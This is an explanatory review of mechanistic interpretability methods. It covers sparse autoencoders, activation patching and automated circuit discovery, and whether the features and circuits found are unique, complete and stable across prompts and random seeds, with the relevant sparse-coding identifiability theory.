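# Are the features and circuits found in language models unique, complete and stable across prompts?

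## How features and circuits are extracted from a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that studies a neural network's internals to try to explain how it computes its outputs. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training method, but training sets the weights, and nobody writes down the algorithm those weights carry out. Most of the field's explanations of language models use features and circuits. A *feature* is a property of the input that researchers think the model represents, such as "this text is in French", usually as a direction in the space of the model's internal vectors. A *circuit* is a set of the model's components and connections that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour.

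*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. The review lists open problems at every step. Three basic doubts arise from how the methods work: a different set of features or a different circuit might fit the model equally well, the circuit might leave out parts that matter, and the finding might hold only for the prompts researchers used to make it.

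### The residual stream and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector and process these vectors through a stack of layers with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between token positions. Each head compares a "query" vector at the current position with "key" vectors at this and earlier positions, and the strength of each match determines how much of that position's "value" vector the head moves to the current position. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position independently of the others.

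Each component adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its value after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right),$$

where $h_0$ encodes the input tokens and the other terms are the outputs of all the attention and MLP blocks so far. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much circuit research rests, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each, and its residual stream holds 768 numbers per token. An *activation* is such a vector: the numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can take out one component's contribution, or swap it for another, and leave the rest alone.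 Circuit research depends on this.

Single neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP, are poor units for an explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads have the same problem.

A common explanation is *superposition*, in which the model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a small network trained to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions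 arranged as a pentagon.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour and at −0.81 along the two directions further round. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. A nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the −0.81, and a small negative offset can remove the 0.31. This works as long as few features are active together. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. If a model uses these extra directions for features, its features cannot all line up with neurons, and any one neuron will take part in several of them.

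Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to a mix of features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and that the standard tool for finding features can return interpretable ones even when there is no superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

That tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Its encoder turns an activation $h$, with $d$ entries, into a longer list of coefficients $z$, and its decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation $\hat h$:

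$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry $z_i$ is the value of one *latent*, a candidate feature. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the latent's decoder vector, the direction that it adds to the reconstruction, and all the decoder vectors together form the *dictionary*. The dictionary is usually several times larger than $d$. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

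$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 \right],$$

averaged over activations from a large body of text. The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero, with $\lambda$ setting how hard it pushes. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active latents directly, but that number changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. They also fix every decoder vector at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could shrink its coefficients, lengthen its decoder vectors to compensate, and lower the penalty without becoming any sparser.

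The penalty also makes coefficients too small, even when a feature is plainly present. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty. It computes $W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}$, keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero, so the researcher directly chooses the number of active latents. Reported values of $k$ are commonly between 32 and 150.

For each trained latent, a researcher can examine the tokens on which it is active, how strongly it activates on them, and its decoder vector. Researchers usually collect the passages on which the latent is most active and look for what they share. Increasingly, another language model reads the passages and proposes a label. A label obtained this way describes a correlation. To test whether the model under study uses the latent's direction, the researcher removes the latent's contribution from the activation, or adds more of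 it, and checks whether the output changes as expected from the label.

The loss is lower when the reconstruction is closer and fewer latents are active. It does not measure whether the latents are meaningful or how later layers use the activation. Any dictionaries with the same loss are therefore equally good results of training.

### Patching one prompt with another

Circuit research starts from the model's *computational graph*. The nodes are components, usually attention heads and MLPs, and an *edge* connects one component's output to a later component's input. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so every later component receives it, and the graph has many edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, treating the query, key and value inputs of each head as separate destinations. Researchers may also use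 a finer graph, with neurons, token positions or SAE latents as nodes.

The standard test case is *indirect object identification* (IOI). One prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such prompts, built from 15 templates. The right name had a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of the prompts. The average difference across all prompts was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

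To find out which parts of the model produce this gap, researchers pair the prompt with a corrupted twin: "When John and Mary went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". The sentence has the same shape, but no name occurs twice, so "John" and "Mary" become about equally likely. *Patching* then takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and note the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
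2. Run it on the twin and store every component's output.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but at one chosen edge deliver the stored output from the twin.

If the logit difference falls in the last run, that edge carried information about the repeated name. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the original into the twin, and check whether this restores the right answer.

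Patching from a twin is one form of *ablation*, which means replacing a component's or an edge's signal with something uninformative. The simplest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the signal's average value. They used an average instead. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so an average over IOI prompts would still carry the information that a name is repeated. They therefore averaged over prompts with three different random names.

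Wang and colleagues worked back from the output, using a form of patching that follows single paths, and found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred before. Others turn the attention of later heads away from that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

The same operation, applied to many edges at once, gives the main test of a finished circuit. Hanna and colleagues write the input to each node $v$ as

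$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u,$$

where $i_e$ is 1 for edges inside the circuit and 0 for all others, $z_u$ is the output of component $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted twin. The circuit thus works on the original prompt while the whole remainder of the model transmits signals from the twin. *Faithfulness* is how closely the result matches the full model. With $b$ for the full model's score on the original prompts, $b'$ for its score on the twins and $m$ for the circuit's score, the normalised value is $(m-b')/(b-b')$. If the full model had a logit difference of 3.5 on the originals and 0 on the twins, a circuit that reached 3.0 would score 0.86. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges and score at least 0.85.

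### Finding the edges automatically

Wang and colleagues did much of their search by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each node, it ablates the incoming edges one at a time, using signals from corrupted prompts, and measures how much further the output distribution moves from the full model's. If the increase is below a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it keeps the edge. On a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. ACDC takes a lot of compute because it has to run the model again for every edge it tests.

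*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all the effects together. The gradient of the loss at a node shows how the loss would respond to a very small change in that node's input. EAP multiplies it by the full change that patching would make:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L,$$

where $L$ is the task score with its sign reversed. Two forward runs, one on each prompt, and one backward pass for the gradients are enough to score every edge, and the researcher keeps those with the largest scores in either direction. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that EAP recovered hand-made circuits better than ACDC overall. As an estimate of patching, though, it was poor. On a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the true patching effects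 ($R^2 = 0.27$).

The straight-line estimate fails when the loss curves between the two prompts. In the worst case the curve is flat at the original prompt, so the gradient is zero and EAP scores the edge as irrelevant even if patching it would wreck the answer. Hanna and colleagues corrected for this with *EAP-IG*, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It blends the token vectors $x$ of the original prompt with the vectors $x'$ of the twin in $m$ steps and averages the gradient over the blends:

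$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

Five steps were enough in their experiments. Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and more faithful on many tasks. Circuits built from true patching effects were sometimes more faithful than either.

### Uniqueness, completeness and stability

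A high faithfulness score is evidence that the circuit can do the task, but it leaves many questions open. Suppose a signal passes through component A and then through either B or C, each of which can complete the task alone.

The circuit {A, B} is faithful, because ablating C changes nothing. It is not *complete*, because a complete circuit includes every part that contributes to the behaviour, including backups such as C. An engineer who relied on this circuit might disable B to stop the behaviour, but it would continue through C. Wang and colleagues found similar backups in GPT-2 small, where "backup" name mover heads take over the copying only after the regular ones are ablated. A simpler check, the *removal test*, deletes the circuit from the model to see whether the behaviour collapses. {A, B} passes this test because removing A is enough to stop the behaviour, so the test doesn't reveal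 that C is missing from the circuit.

A circuit can be faithful or complete without being *unique*. {A, C} is as faithful as {A, B} and passes the same removal test, so finding one gives no reason to reject the other. The full set {A, B, C} is complete, but so is the same set with an idle component D added. To exclude that larger circuit, researchers also ask for *minimality*, which means that a circuit contains no part it could do without. More than one circuit can still qualify, because every practical test has a tolerance and two circuits that differ in many weak edges can both fall within it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in real models, where circuits with different edges turned out to do the same computation.

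Suppose that activations arise as $h = D^* z^* + \epsilon$, where $D^*$ is a true dictionary, $z^*$ contains sparse coefficients and $\epsilon$ is noise. The features are unique, or *identifiable*, if the data and the stated criteria determine $D^*$ and $z^*$ up to harmless changes, such as reordering or rescaling the features. Researchers have not settled whether real activations have such a dictionary. Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different dictionaries when only their random starting weights differ, which is a sign that the features may not be identifiable in practice.

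*Stability* is whether a circuit found on one set of prompts also holds on others. A circuit may be faithful, complete and unique on one sentence template, but a reworded version of the same task may send the signal through a component E that the original prompts did not use. Two tests can check for this, and they can disagree. The first measures the original circuit's faithfulness on the new wording. The second repeats the search on the new wording and compares the two circuits edge by edge. If different circuits can do the same computation, a large difference in edges does not prove that the model has changed its method.

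Barez and colleagues include completeness and stability among five standards for judging any interpretability claim, and they treat the identifiability of SAE features as an unsolved problem. They advise researchers to present a set of SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition of the activations, not as the true features. They are no more confident about circuits, which they estimate typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

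## When sparse features are uniquely determined in theory

Long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, mathematicians studied when sparse descriptions are unique, mainly to compress and restore images and other signals. Their theorems use the same data model as before, $h = Dz + \epsilon$, where the activation $h$ has $n$ entries, the dictionary $D$ has $m > n$ columns $d_1, \dots, d_m$, and the code $z$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries.

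Identifiability allows for reordering and rescaling because no amount of data can rule them out. They leave the product $Dz$ unchanged:

$$Dz = (D\Lambda^{-1}P^\top)(P\Lambda z)$$

for any reordering $P$ and any rescaling $\Lambda$. In an SAE with decoder vectors of length 1 and no negative coefficients, only the order remains free.

Identifiability involves two separate questions: whether an activation has a single sparse code when $D$ is known, and whether the data determine $D$.

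### Codes for a known dictionary

When $D$ has more columns than $h$ has dimensions, $h = Dz$ has infinitely many solutions, so uniqueness has to come from sparsity. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews the classical conditions. The sharper one uses the *spark* of $D$, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If a code has fewer than $\text{spark}(D)/2$ nonzero entries, every other code for the same activation has more nonzero entries.

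To prove this, suppose two different codes $z$ and $z'$ both produce $h$. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, so the columns of $D$ corresponding to the nonzero entries of $z - z'$ are linearly dependent, and there must be at least $\text{spark}(D)$ of them. But if $z$ and $z'$ each have fewer than $\text{spark}(D)/2$ nonzero entries, then $z - z'$ has fewer than $\text{spark}(D)$, which is a contradiction.

Computing the spark means searching through subsets of columns, which is hopeless for a large dictionary. The *mutual coherence* is much easier to compute. For columns of length 1 it is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them:

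$$\mu(D) = \max_{i \neq j} |d_i^\top d_j|.$$

The spark is at least $1 + 1/\mu$, so a code is also unique if it has fewer than $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$ nonzero entries.

Three unit vectors in the plane show how uniqueness fails. Let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Then $d_2 = d_1 + d_3$, and therefore

$$d_1 + d_2 = 2d_1 + d_3.$$

This activation has two codes, $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(2, 0, 1)$, each with two active features. One analyst could report features 1 and 2 and another features 1 and 3, and the activation gives no reason to prefer either answer. The spark is 3, because any two of the vectors are linearly independent but all three together are not, and the coherence is 0.5. Both conditions limit the number of active features to 1.5, so they guarantee uniqueness for one active feature but not for two. A further criterion can select one of the codes. The coefficients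 add up to 2 in the first code and 3 in the second, so an SAE with the usual penalty on the sum has a lower loss with the first. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ has the same loss with either.

The coherence condition is very strict at realistic sizes. Bruckstein and colleagues give a lower limit on the coherence of any $m$ vectors in $n$ dimensions, $\sqrt{(m-n)/(n(m-1))}$. For 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions this is about 0.033, so even the best possible dictionary would guarantee uniqueness for at most 15 active latents. SAEs of this size often have 40 active latents. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. A dictionary with random Gaussian entries has a spark of $n + 1$, which would guarantee uniqueness for up to 384 active latents.

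Trained dictionaries are further from the ideal. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs often learn pairs of latents with nearly opposite decoder vectors, because ReLU and TopK SAEs cannot give a latent a negative coefficient. Such a pair brings the coherence close to 1, so the guarantee covers at most one active latent.

Noise adds another difficulty. If we tilt $d_2$ slightly out of the plane, the three vectors become independent and the spark rises, but the two codes still give almost the same activation. Since SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly, a near-tie is as bad as a tie. The *restricted isometry property* excludes near-ties. It requires that, for some $\delta < 1$,

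$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for every $z$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. If two $k$-sparse codes both reconstruct $h$ to within $\epsilon$, their reconstructions are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, and the codes themselves can be at most $2\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ apart.

Without some condition of this kind, two SAEs could have identical decoder vectors and still represent the same activation with different latents. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder, there is another encoder that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs.

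A unique code may also be hard to find. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Bruckstein and colleagues describe two practical methods that always succeed when the code meets the coherence condition. *Orthogonal matching pursuit* adds one column at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the remaining error. *Basis pursuit* minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead of the number of nonzero coefficients, which is also the idea behind the SAE's penalty. Both methods solve a new optimisation problem for each activation, whereas an SAE computes its code in one pass through the encoder.

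### Recovering the dictionary from data

For the second question, Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved several recovery theorems. One of them makes three assumptions:

1. Every data point is exactly $Dz$, with no noise, and $z$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries.
2. The spark of $D$ is greater than $2k$.
3. For every possible choice of $k$ features out of $m$, the data include $k+1$ points that use those features with randomly drawn coefficients.

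Then, with probability one, any other dictionary of $m$ columns that reproduces all the data with $k$-sparse codes has the same columns as $D$ and the same codes, up to reordering and rescaling.

The case $k = 2$ gives an idea of why this works. Points that use features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and points that use features 1 and 3 lie in another. For each plane, a rival dictionary must contain a pair of columns that spans it. The two planes meet in a single line, the direction of feature 1, and a counting argument shows that the rival must have a column along that line. The argument depends on feature 1 appearing both with and without feature 2. If the two always appeared together, the data would determine only their plane.

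The third assumption can't realistically be met for a language model. With 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, it requires about $10^{98}$ data points, while Nelson and colleagues trained their SAEs on 512 million tokens. Hillar and Sommer point to computer experiments in which dictionary learning succeeded with less data than the theorems require, and with inaccurate measurements, so the real requirement is probably much milder. Their theorems also apply only once training has found a dictionary that fits the data, and don't show whether it will find one.

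### Concepts that fill a plane

Some concepts may be inseparable in this way. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts whose values form a continuum or a cycle, such as years, temperatures, colours and days of the week. In Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for each of these concepts lie along a smooth curve or surface, which they call a *manifold*. When they moved an activation step by step from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses the manifold's shape.

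Suppose that a concept fills a plane with perpendicular unit vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$, so that its activations are $a v_1 + b v_2$. For any angle $\theta$, the vectors

$$w_1 = \cos\theta\, v_1 + \sin\theta\, v_2, \qquad w_2 = -\sin\theta\, v_1 + \cos\theta\, v_2$$

describe the same activations with coefficients $a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta$ and $-a\sin\theta + b\cos\theta$. If most of the activations lay on two lines, sparsity would select the basis along those lines, because each activation would then need only one coefficient. Activations around a circle nearly always need two, whatever the angle, so sparsity selects nothing.

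Requiring nonnegative coefficients does not remove this freedom. Two vectors can then reach only the wedge between them, so covering a circle around the origin takes at least three. Three vectors placed 120 degrees apart reach every point with at most two active, and this remains true if we rotate all three by the same angle. If the activations lie evenly around the circle, the average penalty is also the same at every angle, so the SAE's loss does not determine the angle.

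In such a case, an SAE can recover the plane. Bhalla and colleagues proved a theorem for a manifold that lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace. If some $k$ latents span the subspace, the dictionary's coherence $\mu$ is below $1/(2k-1)$, and the reconstruction error is low, then an ideal sparse decoder represents the whole manifold with those $k$ latents. The coherence condition is the classical one, $k < \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$, rearranged. For a plane, it requires every two decoder vectors to be more than about 70 degrees apart. The theorem does not determine the directions of the individual latents within the subspace.

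The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama did not find such compact groups. Across five types of SAE, the number of latents needed to reconstruct a manifold was well above its dimension. On the years manifold, for example, some latents followed the last digit, activating every ten years, and others carried information about the decade. This mixture of overlapping local detectors, which they call *dilution*, is a second source of ambiguity because a curve can be divided into overlapping pieces in many ways.

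They argue that SAEs trained from different seeds disagree because their dictionaries are different but equally valid descriptions of the same shapes. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, support part of this argument with synthetic data, in which SAEs recovered the subspace of some known features but not the features themselves. If the argument is right, researchers should interpret groups of latents together. The groups are hard to find because latents that cover the same manifold need not point in similar directions. In a comparison on three manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues could separate the groups by which latents were active together, but not by the cosine similarity between decoder vectors.

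### What sparse autoencoders provably recover

The classical theorems apply to any method that fits the data well enough. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine what to expect of SAEs in particular.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) makes a general case for optimism in three steps. First, a network trained to classify data learns a linear function of the hidden variables that generated the data. Second, if at most $K$ of the $N$ variables are active at once, sparse coding can recover them with high probability from an activation of $M$ dimensions, provided that $M$ exceeds some constant times $K\log(N/K)$. Third, the recovered variables have to be judged by tests of human interpretability, since nobody can compare them with the true ones. The condition in the second step is much weaker than the coherence condition. With 40 of 4,096 variables active,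 $K\log(N/K)$ is about 185, so 768 dimensions are enough unless the constant is large.

Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the first two steps don't yet fit together. The theorem behind the first step assumes that there are exactly as many hidden variables as dimensions, and that most of the variables are nonzero at any time. The second step requires the variables to be mostly zero, and it matters for superposition only if there are more variables than dimensions.

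*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) contains an identifiability theorem that allows more features than dimensions. Researchers don't need to know the number of features in advance, because the theorem identifies the smallest set that accounts for the data. It assumes that the number of features in each activation is capped and that features are almost orthogonal. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features minimise the SAE's loss in the limit of extreme sparsity, when nearly every activation contains at most one feature. The proof also assumes that no two features have positive cosine similarity. Outside this limit, an SAE can underestimate features or lose them altogether. SAEs used in practice have dozens of active latents per token, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

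Nelson and colleagues come closer to practice by dropping the reference to true features. They count an SAE as nearly identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data, produce almost the same dictionary and almost the same codes, up to the order and sign of the latents. They prove that this holds if:

- both SAEs reconstruct nearly every activation to within a small error;
- the restricted isometry property holds for the combinations of latents that occur in the data, which is a much weaker demand than all possible combinations;
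- the latents occur in varied enough combinations, so that no two always come together;
- the coefficients within each combination vary enough.

The mismatch between the two SAEs goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

Language-model activations fit all of these assumptions poorly, except perhaps the last. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, had a sizeable reconstruction error, missing 15–18% of the squared length of the activations. Related features tend to have similar directions, which raises the coherence. Features in language are also strongly correlated, and some hardly ever occur alone. If the "Tuesday" feature never appears without the "weekday" feature, one latent that points along the sum of their directions is sparser than two separate latents, so the sparsest dictionary is no longer the true one. Researchers call the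 resulting distortion "absorption".

The theorems also require an encoder that finds the right code, but Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that the usual one-step encoder cannot achieve the best possible recovery. Nelson and colleagues measured the encoder's effect on synthetic data with 4,096 known features in 768 dimensions. They trained SAEs from different seeds, matched their latents, and computed the Jaccard overlap of the latents active on the same input, which is the number active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. For SAEs that allowed negative coefficients, the dictionaries agreed well, with an average cosine of 0.94, but the overlap was only 0.49. The overlap rose to 0.91 when they computed the codes from the same dictionaries with orthogonal matching pursuit, so the encoder accounted for much of the disagreement. SAEs with a five-step encoder reached an overlap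 of 0.997, or 0.87 when many of the true features had similar directions.

This remedy did not work on the language model. On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of all the variants, but the overlap between runs was 0.38, slightly below the 0.40 of an ordinary TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the optimisation is the cause. Another possibility is that the synthetic data, which they built from a sparse dictionary, have a unique set of sparse features and real activations do not.

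### Changing the model to fit the theory

If a model's features are too close together for the theorems to apply, one response is to move them apart. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, did this with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, mainly to study interventions. If later layers read each feature's strength by taking the inner product of the activation with the feature's direction, they receive $D^\top D z$ instead of the true strengths $z$. Because features in superposition interfere, changing one also changes the readings of others. Miller and colleagues proved an upper bound on the resulting error in the output, and this bound shrinks as the average squared cosine between features falls.

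They first fine-tuned an SAE with 65,536 latents, adding a penalty on the squared cosines between decoder vectors. They then froze the decoder, inserted the SAE halfway through the model so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model's attention weights and the SAE's encoder. Both stages used a set of mathematics problems. Stronger penalties produced dictionaries closer to orthogonal without significantly changing accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The dictionary trained without a penalty was the least orthogonal of the four they compared, so features do not seem to become closer to orthogonal without one.

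In one demonstration, they replaced the latent for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman and still correctly calculated how many pages he writes in a year. Across a larger set of such replacements, the penalty made interventions more isolated.

This moves towards the conditions for uniqueness but does not establish them, because the penalty lowers the average squared cosine, while the coherence condition depends on the pair with the largest absolute cosine. Clean interventions are also not evidence that a second training run would find the same latents.

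The procedure also changes which model is being explained. In the adapted model, later layers receive only the SAE's output, so the SAE's latents are part of the computation by construction. But the adapted model has new weights, trained on mathematics around a dictionary that the researchers had shaped in advance, so its features may differ from those of the original Gemma. The method therefore cannot determine which features an existing model uses, though this is not a drawback for someone who intends to deploy the adapted model.

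### Whether there are true features to recover

Recovery theorems in the classical style show that if a sparse dictionary produced the activations, a good enough method will find it. They provide no evidence that such a dictionary exists. Klindt and colleagues call the assumption of hidden variables behind the data somewhat controversial and compare it to belief in a Platonic reality. They think their argument also works under a weaker view, on which features are just properties that one can extract from the data. Even then, the argument needs a fixed set of properties that the activations correspond to.

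Interpretability is an imperfect test of whether a feature is the true one when the ground truth is unknown. Klindt and colleagues assume that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture of several, but they also show that human judgements of similarity depend on context. Asked for the odd one out among "apple", "orange" and "android", a person thinking of fruit picks "android", while a person thinking of operating systems picks "orange". A correct dictionary can also look meaningless. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which researchers learned a dictionary from randomly compressed photographs. Its columns looked like noise, but the codes matched those learned from the original photographs.

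Nelson and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only for agreement between runs. They regard agreement as a minimum requirement, because two SAEs that propose different features as the model's mechanism cannot both be right. Bhalla and colleagues hold that two such SAEs can be equally valid. They disagree largely about what an SAE is supposed to describe. If the model represents a concept as a plane, two rotated bases describe the same plane and contradict each other only if someone reads the individual latents as the model's own units. Most SAE research makes claims about single latents, and for those claims Nelson and colleagues' stricter standard is the right one. Agreement is still only a minimum, since two SAEs with the same architecture and loss can make the same mistake.

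## How features change with the random seed, and what reduces the change

Researchers have to match the latents of one training run to those of another before they can check whether the runs agree. The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,041 in another.

### Matching two dictionaries

The usual measure of similarity between two latents is the cosine between their decoder vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The quickest method pairs each latent in run A with the most similar latent in run B, so several latents in A can have the same match. One-to-one matching prevents this, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity.

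Suppose latent A1 has a cosine of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, and A2 has a cosine of 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 1.0, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65, so the Hungarian algorithm returns the second pairing.

Every latent gets a partner in this way, even if it has no real counterpart. Researchers therefore either average the cosines over all pairs or count the pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7. This threshold is far above chance, since in 768 dimensions the best match for a random vector among 16,384 other random vectors has a cosine of only about 0.15. But it is also loose, because two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart.

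The measured overlap between two SAEs can depend heavily on the threshold for counting a latent as shared. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared an SAE for Alibaba's open language model Qwen3-8B with a second SAE trained on ten times as much data. The two shared 73% of their latents at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7.

### How many latents two runs share

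Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. They matched the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

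By this rule, two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. The cosines formed two clusters, one from close matches and one from latents that were barely related to their assigned partners. Paulo and Belrose call the latents in the second cluster "orphans".

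Training more SAEs slowly reduced the number of orphans, which are latents with no counterpart in any of the other SAEs. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE were still orphans. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unique to one run however many runs were added.

Many of the orphans were interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and tested how well the description predicted which new passages would activate it. Latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well. One latent activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet its similarity to its assigned partner in the other run was only about 0.1. A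 researcher who had trained only the other SAE would probably have missed it.

The overlap between seeds fell when Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries or allowed more active latents, and rose when they trained for longer. It was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. On GPT-2, TopK SAEs overlapped less than ReLU SAEs trained with the usual penalty, even at a similar sparsity. Earlier studies had found that more than 90% of latents were shared between seeds on GPT-2, but they used ReLU SAEs with fewer latents.

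### Latents that nearly always or almost never return

A comparison of two runs cannot show whether a missing latent is rare across runs or just happened to be missing once. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time, and saw the same billion tokens in the same order. For each latent $i$ of one chosen SAE, they estimated a *reappearance probability*, the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contained a similar latent:

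$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right].$$

Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the latent's decoder vector, $d_j^{(k)}$ are the decoder vectors of SAE $k$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average over all latents was about 0.75, meaning that another run had a match for about three quarters of them on average. Few latents were close to this average, though. About half reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. About a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

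Stable and unstable latents were active on different things. In descriptions written by a language model, the word "substring" appeared for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones. A typical unstable latent was active on words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one on reflexive pronouns. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

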